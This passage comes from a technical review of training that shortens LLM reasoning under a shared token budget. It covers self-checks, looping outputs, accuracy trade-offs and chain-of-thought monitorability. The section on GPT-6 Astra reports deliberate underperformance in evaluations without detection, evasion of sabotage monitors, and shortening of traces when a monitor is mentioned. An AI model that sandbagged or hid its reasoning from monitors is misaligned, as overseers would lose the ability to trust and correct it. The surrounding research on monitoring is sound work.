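The later reasoning looks most wasteful on MATH-500, where it takes almost half of the tokens, but it also prevents more than half of the errors there. That share is so large because the model makes few errors on this benchmark. The detector probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because it sometimes stops before the model has really proposed an answer, but the checks are still useful despite the tokens they use.

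Kang and colleagues count only what happens after a complete answer, but models also check intermediate results. Chang and colleagues call checks of a complete answer outcome verification and checks of intermediate results process verification. They found that outcome verification dominates the text after the answer has settled, but they explicitly don't claim that all verification is unhelpful.

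Checks on intermediate results seem to find errors more often than checks on complete answers. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label every step in traces from four reasoning models. Steps in which a model commented on or re-examined its own reasoning often made up about a third of the total. In Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85–95% of the rechecks merely confirmed it. Up to 5–15% of the rechecks may therefore have found an error, compared with 2% for complete answers.

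Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, counted an average of 19.1 checks per trace during the derivation and 6.1 checks of the final answer. If 5–15% of those 19 checks found something to correct, each trace would contain roughly one to three corrections. This estimate is rough because the two teams studied different models and defined a check differently, but it shows how checking can be important even if most checks find nothing.

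Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also examined the steps in which a model explicitly corrected itself. The corrections were more likely to be right than the original steps, and significantly more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. The main weakness is that a language model labelled the links between steps, including those that mark a correction, and its agreement with the researchers' own annotations was only 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead edited 30 of the automatic annotations, the score was 0.87.

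BCR's examples include both kinds of check. In a problem about the area of a heptagon, JustRL rechecked individual terms of the sum after it had already obtained 588, and dropping that sort of recheck is usually safe. In the factorisation problem, it rechecked conditions partway through. At one point it gave a final answer of 2,016, then wrote "wait" again and eventually arrived at 117. So at least one of the checks that Yang and colleagues describe as adding nothing new seems to have corrected the answer. But the wrong number appeared after a long stretch of rechecking, which may have caused the error.

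Checking can make answers worse. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models went through several rounds of judging their own responses and revising the ones they thought were wrong. They became better at flagging wrong answers but worse at leaving right ones alone, and on average a simple version of this procedure made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. These checks were prompted reviews of finished responses, not the spontaneous checks in a reasoning trace, so the result doesn't show that spontaneous checks also do more harm than good.

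BCR training would favour dropping some useful checks. In Kang and colleagues' early-stopping test, the reasoning after the first answer used an average of 4,524 tokens and gained 3.8 points of accuracy. That gain is worth having on a single problem, but BCR caps three problems at 5,120 tokens in total, so using that many extra tokens on one would usually leave too few to answer the other two.

The size of BCR's token savings also suggests that it removes more than redundant checks. Long and colleagues built a system that looks up similar past checks and interrupts a new one if the earlier ones found nothing. It saved up to 20.3% of tokens with comparable accuracy, about half of BCR's smallest saving with the 1.5B model. The comparison is loose because the models differ and training can also shorten the wording, but redundant checks alone probably don't explain a reduction as large as BCR's.

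### Does the model know which checks to skip?

Ideally, a model would check most where it is most likely to be wrong. Reasoning models don't do this well. Long and colleagues found the highest proportion of reflective steps on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those on AIME. Kang and colleagues found that models reconsidered their answers more often on easier benchmarks. Training could therefore remove checks selectively, and a model that dropped them mainly on easy problems would be allocating its reasoning adaptively.

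A fall in the number of checks doesn't necessarily mean that a model has judged them unnecessary, because the number can change for unrelated reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model continued nearly finished traces with different amounts of extra text in the prompt. Adding 16,000 tokens reduced the share of continuations containing "wait" from 11% to 5%, and raised the share that finished reasoning from 21% to 46%. The reasoning so far was identical, so the need for a check hadn't changed. BCR's single-problem tests add no such text, so this effect can't explain their results.

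A better test would be to give a model the same reasoning before and after BCR, in both a sound version and one with planted errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses partly corrupted reasoning in this way to measure how often models notice errors and recover. If BCR removes only redundant checks, the trained model should check sound reasoning less but still repair errors as often as before. If the model has instead learned to check less in general, it should also repair fewer errors.

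### Three reasons for going straight to one method

Yang and colleagues suggest that the trained model has learned to recognise problems better because of competition for tokens. But the traces would look equally direct if the model's first choices were no better than before and it had stopped considering alternatives. It might also have learned which technique goes with each kind of problem in DeepMath-103K, though that might not help it with unfamiliar problems.

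The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | First method works | Model switches when the first method fails | Unfamiliar types of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recognition | More often | As often as before | The improvement remains |
| Less exploration | As often as before | Less often | Traces are shorter, with more failures |
| Familiarity with the training problems | More often on similar problems | As often as before | The improvement shrinks or disappears |

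Of these, less exploration is the most worrying for accuracy. Long and colleagues distinguish rechecking a result from rethinking the approach. Their system deliberately leaves rethinking alone because a model often needs it when its first approach is flawed, but BCR does nothing to protect it.

Researchers could test whether the trained model makes better first choices or explores less by sampling many traces per problem from both models and cutting each trace where the model commits to its first method. The starting model would finish all of them, with a generous token limit. Suppose it solves 55% of the problems from its own openings and 70% from the trained model's. The trained model's first choices would be better, because the same model finished both sets of traces. If both figures were 55%, the trained model's directness would come from exploring less. The cut has to come at the choice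 of method. If it came after a fixed number of tokens, the trained model's openings would have an advantage because they get further in the same number of tokens.

The starting model tends to switch methods, so it might recover from a bad first choice, which could hide some of the difference between the models. Researchers would therefore also need to record whether the first method led to the answer and how often each model abandoned failing methods.

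Problems that call for methods rare in the training data would be a better test for familiarity than BCR's tests, which are all in mathematics or closely related subjects. DeepMath-103K describes its problems as decontaminated, meaning they were screened to remove those that also appear in common tests. That guards against memorised answers but not against practice with the same techniques. The missing single-problem control run would also help, because it would give a model the same familiarity without the competition for tokens.

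There is some evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning improves first attempts. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. The 7B model gained 7.7 points from more accurate first answers and only 0.1 from later reflection, while the 32B model gained 4.6 and 0.3. BCR might likewise improve the first attempt enough to make up for lost checks. But a better first answer could come from choosing a better method or from carrying out the same method more accurately, and these gains came from training without a shared budget.

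BCR's accuracy figures don't settle the matter either. The 4B model's gains are consistent with better recognition, but many were tiny. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model lost 3.8 points, close to the 3.0 points that Qwen3-8B lost when it was stopped at its first answer. This could be a coincidence, but we would expect a similar loss if the 1.5B model had mostly learned to stop checking and exploring sooner.

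## Fewer loops and runaway outputs

Repeated checks make a response longer, but most of these responses still reach an answer. In a worse failure, the model repeats itself until it hits the token limit and never answers. One such response can use as many tokens as ten ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues say in their April paper that BCR prevents this "catastrophic degeneration". Whether BCR prevents it depends partly on why models start to loop.

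### Which models loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks one. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it samples from the unmodified probabilities.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at temperature 0 and looped less as the temperature rose.

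Larger models looped less. At temperature 0, the rate was 76% for the 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 49% for the 7B and 37% for the 32B. Models trained by distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher's responses, also looped more than their teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and OpenThinker3-7B in 10%, compared with 4% for their teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

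The effect of difficulty also fits this explanation. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now write it out, and this kind of loop was more common on problems they could solve.

Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. A higher temperature therefore reduces looping without necessarily correcting what the model learned badly.

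### Two ways to get stuck

To see how learning errors produce loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, and one branch leads to the goal. In the training examples, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch is hard because the model has to trace each branch through a shuffled list of connections.

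Suppose the model can't tell $n$ branches apart. If the examples jump back with probability $p$, the best it can do is give

$$P(\text{jump back})=p,\qquad P(\text{each branch})=\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and five branches, each branch gets a probability of 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back, so greedy decoding jumps back every time. A perfect learner would give the correct branch 0.7 and go straight to the goal. The trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and at temperature 0 it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, against 20% for picking a branch at random. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model avoiding risk.

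They also trained a version on examples that sometimes explored the wrong branches. At temperature 1 it reached the goal 72.25% of the time, but its responses averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

In another version of the task, the examples showed random choices among the five branches, with a return to the start after each dead end. Nothing in this version was hard to learn, and the model's probabilities were close to the correct 0.2 each. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, however slight its lead, and the same branch ranked first on consecutive visits to the junction 80.46% of the time. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60.29% of the time, although the model never took it, so the persistence can't come only from copying earlier choices.

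These correlated errors held accuracy to 44.43% at temperature 0. At higher temperatures it rose to about 99%, with responses no longer than a perfect learner's. Training on examples that slightly favoured unvisited branches stopped the repetition even at temperature 0. (All these figures come from corrected runs, after a reader found a padding error in the original training.)

Traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B resemble both patterns. On one problem, the model kept restating that the two letters of each pair go in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from the teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful insight. On another problem, the model made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction each time it restarted.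 Each example is a single trace, so they illustrate the two mechanisms but don't show how often either occurs.

A loop also becomes more likely to continue the longer it runs. When Pipis and colleagues made looping examples 0.1% of the training data for the first task, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop went on.

### Repeated digits, repeated sentences and "wait"

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, distinguish numerical loops, which repeat a cycle of digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long division, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. The table gives the share of responses that looped for some of the models:

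| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0% | 0.8% |

Numerical loops are common in every kind of model, while statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. Duan and colleagues find no significant relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in both families of reasoning models in the table, statement loops become rarer as the models get larger. Numerical loops don't, and in Qwen3 they become more common. The two papers could both be right if the loops on AIME problems were mostly repeated statements.

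Numerical loops usually begin when a long calculation fills the context with digits, while statement loops tend to begin when the model can't find a solution but keeps trying. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 others and found that sentences starting with words such as "Wait" and "But" were unusually common just before the repetition began. The model's attention, which determines how strongly earlier tokens influence the next one, also concentrated on these words.

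Duan and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention drives the loop. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a stuck model would probably write "wait" more often whatever caused the loop. BCR's printed traces contain fewer such words after training. This change could prevent some loops if the words help to cause them, but if they are only a symptom, the model could still get stuck.

The model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes the next token, also change during a loop. Simple classifiers trained on these states distinguished looping from normal text with 99.1–99.8% accuracy in two models. They detect loops that have already begun, which a program that searched for repeated text could probably do about as well. A warning is more useful before the wording starts to repeat. Duan and colleagues sorted the hidden states of whole sentences into 200 clusters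 and found an example in which the model was already cycling through the same few clusters while its sentences still differed in wording.

Their method for predicting statement loops relies on this early stage. It monitors the hidden states for the shift that accompanies a surge of reflective sentences, adds up the deviations from normal, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They report that it predicts loops in several models.

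### The 32,677-token response

BCR's most dramatic example is the BRUMO problem about a common root. JustRL, the 1.5B starting model, used 32,677 of the 32,768 tokens allowed without giving an answer. According to Yang and colleagues, it kept trying values of $n$ and backtracking, became less coherent after about 15,000 tokens, and produced only stray digits and punctuation beyond 25,000. After BCR training, the model answered correctly in 2,692 tokens, although its printed solution leaves out a necessary step.

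The 4B model provides a similar example on a problem about a triangular array of numbers. The starting version wrote 32,577 tokens, ending in long strings of repeated digits. The trained version found a formula for the row sums and answered correctly in 10,096 tokens.

The early part of JustRL's response resembles the repeated restarts that Pipis and colleagues describe. The ending is harder to classify because numerical loops usually repeat an orderly cycle, and the printed fragment is irregular. The ending may reflect a more general breakdown that began after a long unsuccessful search.

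Yang and colleagues tested at temperature 0.6, so greedy decoding did not cause the runaway outputs. The starting model may have contributed, because JustRL was trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had the highest loop rate of the nine models at temperature 0. JustRL had already had thousands of steps of training with an accuracy-only reward, so that reward had not eliminated runaway outputs.

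### Repair or an earlier exit

BCR might make the model less likely to start looping at any given point in a response. Or that tendency might be unchanged, and the model might finish before it reaches the lengths at which loops usually occur. Yang and colleagues' description fits the second explanation better, since they say the model learns to commit to an answer "before entering these degenerate generation regimes".

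An earlier exit could reduce loops substantially by itself. If a loop has a constant chance $h$ of starting in each 1,000 tokens, then a response that would otherwise run to $L$ tokens loops with probability

$$1-(1-h)^{L/1000}.$$

With $h$ at 1%, the probability of a loop is about 8% for a response of 8,500 tokens and 3% for one of 3,200. These lengths are roughly JustRL's averages on AIME 2025 before and after BCR. The loop rate falls by more than half even though the model is just as likely to get stuck at each point. If loops start only after 10,000 tokens, neither response would loop.

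The training set-up also supports an earlier exit as the explanation for the BRUMO case. The 1.5B model's rollouts stopped at 5,120 tokens in training, so the reward could not have directly penalised a collapse that began at 15,000. BCR could still have penalised loops that began earlier, and the model might have generalised from those. JustRL's previous training had a limit of 16,000 tokens, close to where this response lost coherence. The model may break down at lengths it never practised in reinforcement learning, but one trace with approximate token positions is weak evidence for that.

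Length alone doesn't cause the collapse. The starting 4B model wrote 28,830 tokens on a logic puzzle and got it right.

A fair test would compare loop rates at the same length and temperature. Researchers should take the responses that have reached, say, 8,000 tokens without a loop, and measure what fraction start one in the next 1,000. Matching responses by their final length wouldn't work, because a looping response usually runs to the limit. Even when compared at 8,000 tokens, the trained model's responses that get that far might come from harder problems, since it finishes the easy ones sooner.

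Researchers could avoid this difficulty by giving both models the same unfinished traces. They could cut the starting model's traces at 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, before any loop begins, and have each model continue them many times at temperatures 0 and 0.6. If the trained model loops less while reasoning for just as long as the starting model, training has made it less prone to looping at a given length. If it loops less only because it answers soon after the cut, the benefit comes from stopping earlier. The 4B model would suit this test best because it still writes long responses after training.

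### How many responses ran away?

Neither BCR paper reports how often the models looped or hit the token limit in tests before and after training, so the claim that BCR prevents runaway outputs rests on selected cases. In four of the April paper's 16 comparisons, the starting model never answered, and two of those four ended in meaningless text. The October follow-up warns that its examples were chosen for illustration and should not be averaged into a benchmark result. The April paper reports that its software recovered an answer from 99.2% of responses, but this figure pools all training runs and evaluations.

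Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses at temperature 0, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with some additional reinforcement learning, looped in 45%. On LoopBench the rates were 41.2% and 41.9%. The extra training evidently didn't reduce looping, though the pair isn't a clean test of an accuracy-only reward. Truncation became much less frequent while Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained with their 8,192-token cap, but this doesn't show that loops became rarer, because a cap also cuts off long but sound reasoning.

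The averages published in BCR put an upper bound on how many responses could have reached the token limit. If the models made one attempt at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, as their scores suggest, JustRL wrote about 254,000 tokens in total, enough for at most seven responses at the limit. The trained model wrote about 95,000 tokens, enough for at most two.

Within those limits, runaway outputs could account for very little of the shortening or nearly all of it. If five of JustRL's responses had run to the limit, replacing them with responses of 3,173 tokens, the trained model's average, and leaving the other 25 unchanged would have cut the average from 8,482 tokens to about 3,550. That cut is 93% of the reported reduction. The median length, or a count of the responses that hit the limit, would show whether this happened.

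## What shorter reasoning costs in accuracy and in oversight

Training that replaces a runaway response with a short correct one loses nothing. Shortening a trace that was still making progress can reduce accuracy, which may be why BCR's 1.5B model did worse on MATH-500. Shortening such a trace also removes text that could have shown a person or a monitoring program why the model answered as it did.

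### The best length is often in the middle

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) studied how accuracy depends on length by training many versions of three small models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base). They trained some versions without an explicit length control and varied the control's strength in the others. One method penalises every token, but more heavily on problems that the model usually solves. Fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded the 16,000-token cap at the start, so truncation probably had less influence here than in most of the experiments described so far.

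Accuracy generally rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. In the clearest case, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per problem, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Each version attempted each of the 30 problems 64 times, so sampling error is only about one point, but the gap might change if the training were repeated. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose and fell in the same way on all four mathematics benchmarks and in coding tests.

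On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, however, accuracy kept rising with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suspect that even the versions with the longest reasoning were below the best length for those problems. The unpenalised Qwen3-1.7B also matched or slightly beat the best penalised version. A penalty that improves accuracy on one benchmark can therefore be too strong for a harder one.

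Very short and very long traces fail in different ways. When traces are too short, repeated attempts at a problem don't settle on a dominant answer. When they are too long, the most common answer is right on more problems, but more of the attempts give something else. The researchers call the share of attempts outside the most common answer "mode leakage". An invented example with two problems and ten attempts at each shows how accuracy can fall while the most common answer improves:

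| Version | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Accuracy | Most common answer right | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium traces | 9 right | 3 right, 5 with the same wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 problems | 30% |
| Long traces | 6 right | 5 right, all wrong answers different | 55% | 2 of 2 problems | 45% |

The long version would give a user better results with a majority vote over many attempts, but worse results with a single answer.

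Part of the decline in accuracy may come from responses that never finish, rather than from reasoning that goes on too long and reaches a wrong answer. When Nohara and colleagues doubled the test limit for the 1.5B model to 64,000 tokens, about as many responses still hit the limit. They conclude that truncation doesn't explain why the longest versions do worse. But a response that needs more than 64,000 tokens for a school competition problem is probably stuck in a loop, and loops lower accuracy without changing which answer is most common.

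Their preliminary runs also show that responses can get shorter when training is failing. When the algorithm made 16 updates from each batch of rollouts, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses got shorter and its scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 fell. With one update per batch, responses grew and scores held steady. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the token probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training. The reported difference between the runs was their batch settings, so higher reward for shorter responses doesn't seem to explain the shortening in the first run.

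### When shorter answers stop being better

Training can safely shorten a model's reasoning if its shorter attempts at a problem are also its better ones. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, tracked this by computing the correlation between length and correctness within each group of rollouts and averaging across groups. With two kinds of explicit length penalty at three strengths, the correlation started out negative, meaning that shorter attempts were more often right, and rose towards zero as responses got shorter. Stronger penalties made both length and accuracy fall faster.

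The paper defines a negative correlation as overthinking and a positive one as underthinking. It describes the correlation as approaching zero but not crossing it, so the change of sign is a proposed boundary that was not observed.

The same correlation also determines how an accuracy-only reward affects length. If we leave out GRPO's division by response length, then for a group of $S$ rollouts with lengths $\ell_j$ and rewards $R_j$,

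$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}A_j\,\ell_j=\operatorname{corr}(R,\ell)\,\sigma_\ell ,$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. Apart from a scale factor, this is the measure that came to +250 for the four example rollouts. The pressure towards brevity from a reward for correct answers therefore fades as the correlation approaches zero, whereas a length penalty can keep pushing after that.

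Wang, Deng and colleagues also trained models with an accuracy-only reward. Each cell gives average accuracy and then average tokens on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9%, 9,250 | 68.4%, 8,809 | 55.6%, 7,624 |
| Accuracy-only reward | 70.6%, 5,998 | 69.5%, 5,689 | 60.6%, 7,384 |
| Penalty relative to the group | 64.4%, 3,967 | 60.3%, 2,993 | 60.6%, 5,792 |
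| Penalty with a fixed length bound | 67.6%, 4,311 | 66.3%, 4,712 | 61.6%, 5,585 |
| Implicit Compression Regularization | 71.7%, 5,133 | 71.3%, 4,716 | 61.7%, 6,448 |

The accuracy-only reward shortened the two Qwen3 models' responses by about 35% and slightly improved their accuracy. So reasoning can get shorter without lowering average accuracy, at least when the starting model is verbose. The distilled model's accuracy improved more, but its responses hardly got shorter.

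All of these runs had a cap of 8,192 tokens, which makes the correlation harder to interpret. Suppose four attempts would all be right, at 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens. The cap cuts off the last one, so it is marked wrong, and the correlation between length and correctness is about −0.70. As responses get shorter, fewer of them hit the cap and the correlation rises, even if the model hasn't lost any useful reasoning. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that training has removed most of the waste without yet doing any damage.

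The accuracy figures are better evidence of damage, and most of the damage is on hard problems. The group-based penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 61.9% to 43.8%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell only from 94.8% to 93.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the same model used 69% fewer tokens and lost 1.6 points. A developer who tested only on easier questions would conclude that shorter reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy.

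Implicit Compression Regularization, the paper's proposed method, gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct response in each group. The reward contains no length penalty, but the rule selects responses by length, so it is still an efficiency signal. On Qwen3-4B, average length was almost identical to that under the penalty with a fixed bound, but accuracy was five points higher. If that gap holds up in repeated runs, the accuracy lost by shortening reasoning depends on which tokens the training removes as well as how many.

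### What a reader can detect in the trace

Accuracy tests don't measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can detect what drives the model's answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. A shorter trace might be easier to monitor because it contains less padding, or harder because the model has left out the revealing step.

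A common test adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. A second model, the monitor, then reads the trace and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, calculate a score for each problem:

$$M=\min\!\left(\frac{f}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1},\,1\right)\sqrt{n_0\,n_1} .$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of attempts that give the hinted answer with and without the hint, and $f$ is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. $n_0$ is the share of attempts without the hint that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and $n_1$ is the same share for attempts where the model saw the hint but didn't follow it.

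Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in three of four attempts with the hint and one of four without it. The hint then accounts for two-thirds of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags one of the three hinted answers and raises no false alarms, the score is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5.

Xiong and colleagues also provide a direct test of one form of implicit length pressure. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics for 400 steps, with a reward for correct answers and format only, and varied the completion cap. Each row gives one model's scores on four kinds of test problem:

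| Training cap | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The tightest cap gave the most monitorable traces on average, while the looser caps gave slightly better task performance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that looser caps encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor. The choice of training problems mattered more than the cap. With the cap at 4,096, the average score was 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones.

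This result counts against the fear that any pressure to be brief makes a model more opaque, but it comes from a single small model. The score also excludes problems where the hint had no effect, so the three versions may have been scored on somewhat different problems.

A high monitorability score may not mean that the written reasoning produced the answer. Across the paper's training runs, monitorability tended to be higher when the model attended more strongly to the prompt, and lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. A model could therefore mention the hint while its answer depended little on the rest of the trace. To check for this, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the hint scores for Qwen3-4B, but agreed less consistently for the 1.5B model used in the cap experiment.

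### Side effects of explicit penalties

Most of the other evidence comes from explicit length penalties, so applying it to a cap or a shared budget is an inference. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists such penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* gives an example in which a model has to keep track of coin flips. A length penalty that conflicted with the task led the model to use abbreviations, and a reader could no longer be sure what they referred to.

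In a two-week project, two researchers found the opposite effect with hints. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with a penalty on the length of correct answers. They tested the models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. The more the training shortened the models' mathematics traces, the more often their traces openly relied on the hint. With the strongest penalty, shorter responses alone did not explain about 59% of the increase. Accuracy on AIME 2025 appeared to hold, but the check used only one attempt per problem, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

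These results may not conflict. Tracking coin flips takes many tokens, so a length penalty rewards compressed notes. But citing the professor is a shorter way to justify an answer than inventing a derivation. A penalty could therefore make traces more open in hint tests and less readable on tasks that need long records.

The definition of openness also matters. Earlier work that searched traces for words such as "professor" found that length penalties reduced openness. But a keyword search also counts a trace as open when the model mentions the professor and then writes that it is ignoring the advice.

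The penalised Qwen3-4B also took more shortcuts. Its accuracy at counting spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94% to 84%, partly because it sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. When asked to rewrite a program, a more heavily penalised version often left out code that it should have copied, and a monitor couldn't detect this from the trace. The hint test would not detect that kind of failure.

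A cap puts less pressure on a model to abbreviate once its responses fit comfortably within it. None of these experiments used a shared budget, so we can't infer from them whether BCR makes traces easier or harder to monitor.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. Overall, however, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

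The overview doesn't attribute the decrease to length pressure. The Stack quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", and reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said the company would keep investigating the cause. If monitorability fell even among outputs of similar length, shorter traces alone can't explain the decrease. Training for brevity could still have changed what the model writes at a given length, but OpenAI's published explanation contains no evidence of this.

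Astra's traces can also get shorter for a reason unrelated to saving tokens. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's system card, a technical report on the model, as saying that in one evaluation just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately. An observer who saw only the lower token count might mistake this for efficiency.

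## Whether the model responds to the pressure it is under

If a model adjusts its token use to how scarce tokens are, its reasoning should change when the scarcity changes. Testing BCR on one problem at a time can't show whether it does. In the April paper, Yang and colleagues also tested the 1.5B model with up to five problems in one prompt, so more answers had to share one response.

### One to five problems per prompt

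The table below compares the BCR-trained model with JustRL, the model it was trained from. Each cell gives the result with one problem per prompt, then with five. The percentages in brackets show how much of the single-problem length remains with five.

| Benchmark | BCR accuracy (%) | BCR tokens per problem | JustRL accuracy (%) | JustRL tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 → 16.7 | 3,173 → 930 (29%) | 40.0 → 26.7 | 8,482 → 2,458 (29%) |
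| AMC 2023 | 87.5 → 50.0 | 2,637 → 1,013 (38%) | 85.0 → 22.5 | 5,713 → 4,584 (80%) |
| Minerva | 48.5 → 30.9 | 2,494 → 826 (33%) | 43.4 → 19.1 | 5,413 → 3,126 (58%) |
| MATH-500 | 87.6 → 79.0 | 1,868 → 839 (45%) | 91.4 → 63.2 | 3,099 → 2,205 (71%) |
| Olympiad | 62.9 → 40.0 | 2,969 → 1,051 (35%) | 62.1 → 26.1 | 7,017 → 3,222 (46%) |

Both models write less per problem when a prompt contains more problems. On AIME 2025 they shorten their reasoning by the same proportion, although JustRL wasn't trained on prompts with several problems. BCR therefore didn't create this response, and Yang and colleagues designed the method after noticing the response in untrained models. On the other four benchmarks, the BCR-trained model shortens its reasoning by a larger proportion than JustRL.

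The AIME ratios are rough. The test limit of 32,768 tokens covers the whole response, so with five problems the average can't exceed 6,554 tokens per problem. JustRL averaged more than that on single AIME problems, so some of its reduction was unavoidable. A single very long response could also exaggerate the trained model's reduction. If one of its 30 single-problem responses ran to the limit, the other 29 averaged about 2,150 tokens, and its five-problem average of 930 tokens per problem is 43% of that.

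As problems were added to the prompt, the trained model kept more of its accuracy than JustRL on four of the five benchmarks. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell 8.6 points from one problem to five, while JustRL's fell 28.2. The exception was AIME 2025, where JustRL solved eight of the 30 problems at five per prompt and the trained model solved five. A gap of three problems could easily be chance, but it contradicts the paper's conclusion that the trained model is more accurate at every group size. The paper also describes a token advantage that widens as problems are added, but on AIME the advantage grows from 63% with one problem to 75% with four, then falls to 62% with five.

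Yang and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to strategic allocation, and say that JustRL compresses indiscriminately. Unlike JustRL, the trained model had also practised this kind of prompt throughout BCR training. JustRL may also have lost marks for how it presented its answers. The scoring program looks for numbered answers, and if it finds none it assigns boxed expressions to problems in order, which goes wrong when a model boxes an intermediate result. The paper doesn't report how often this happened for each model, or give token counts for individual problems within a group, which would show whether the harder ones got more tokens.

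Tokens per problem fell with each increase in group size from one problem to five on all five benchmarks. The April paper calls this a "task-scaling law" and reports it only for the 1.5B model. In their October follow-up, Yang and colleagues keep the group size at three and say they are not making a task-scaling claim.

### Short answers with tokens to spare

Multiplying the tokens per problem by the number of problems gives the average length of a whole response. The ranges below cover the five benchmarks:

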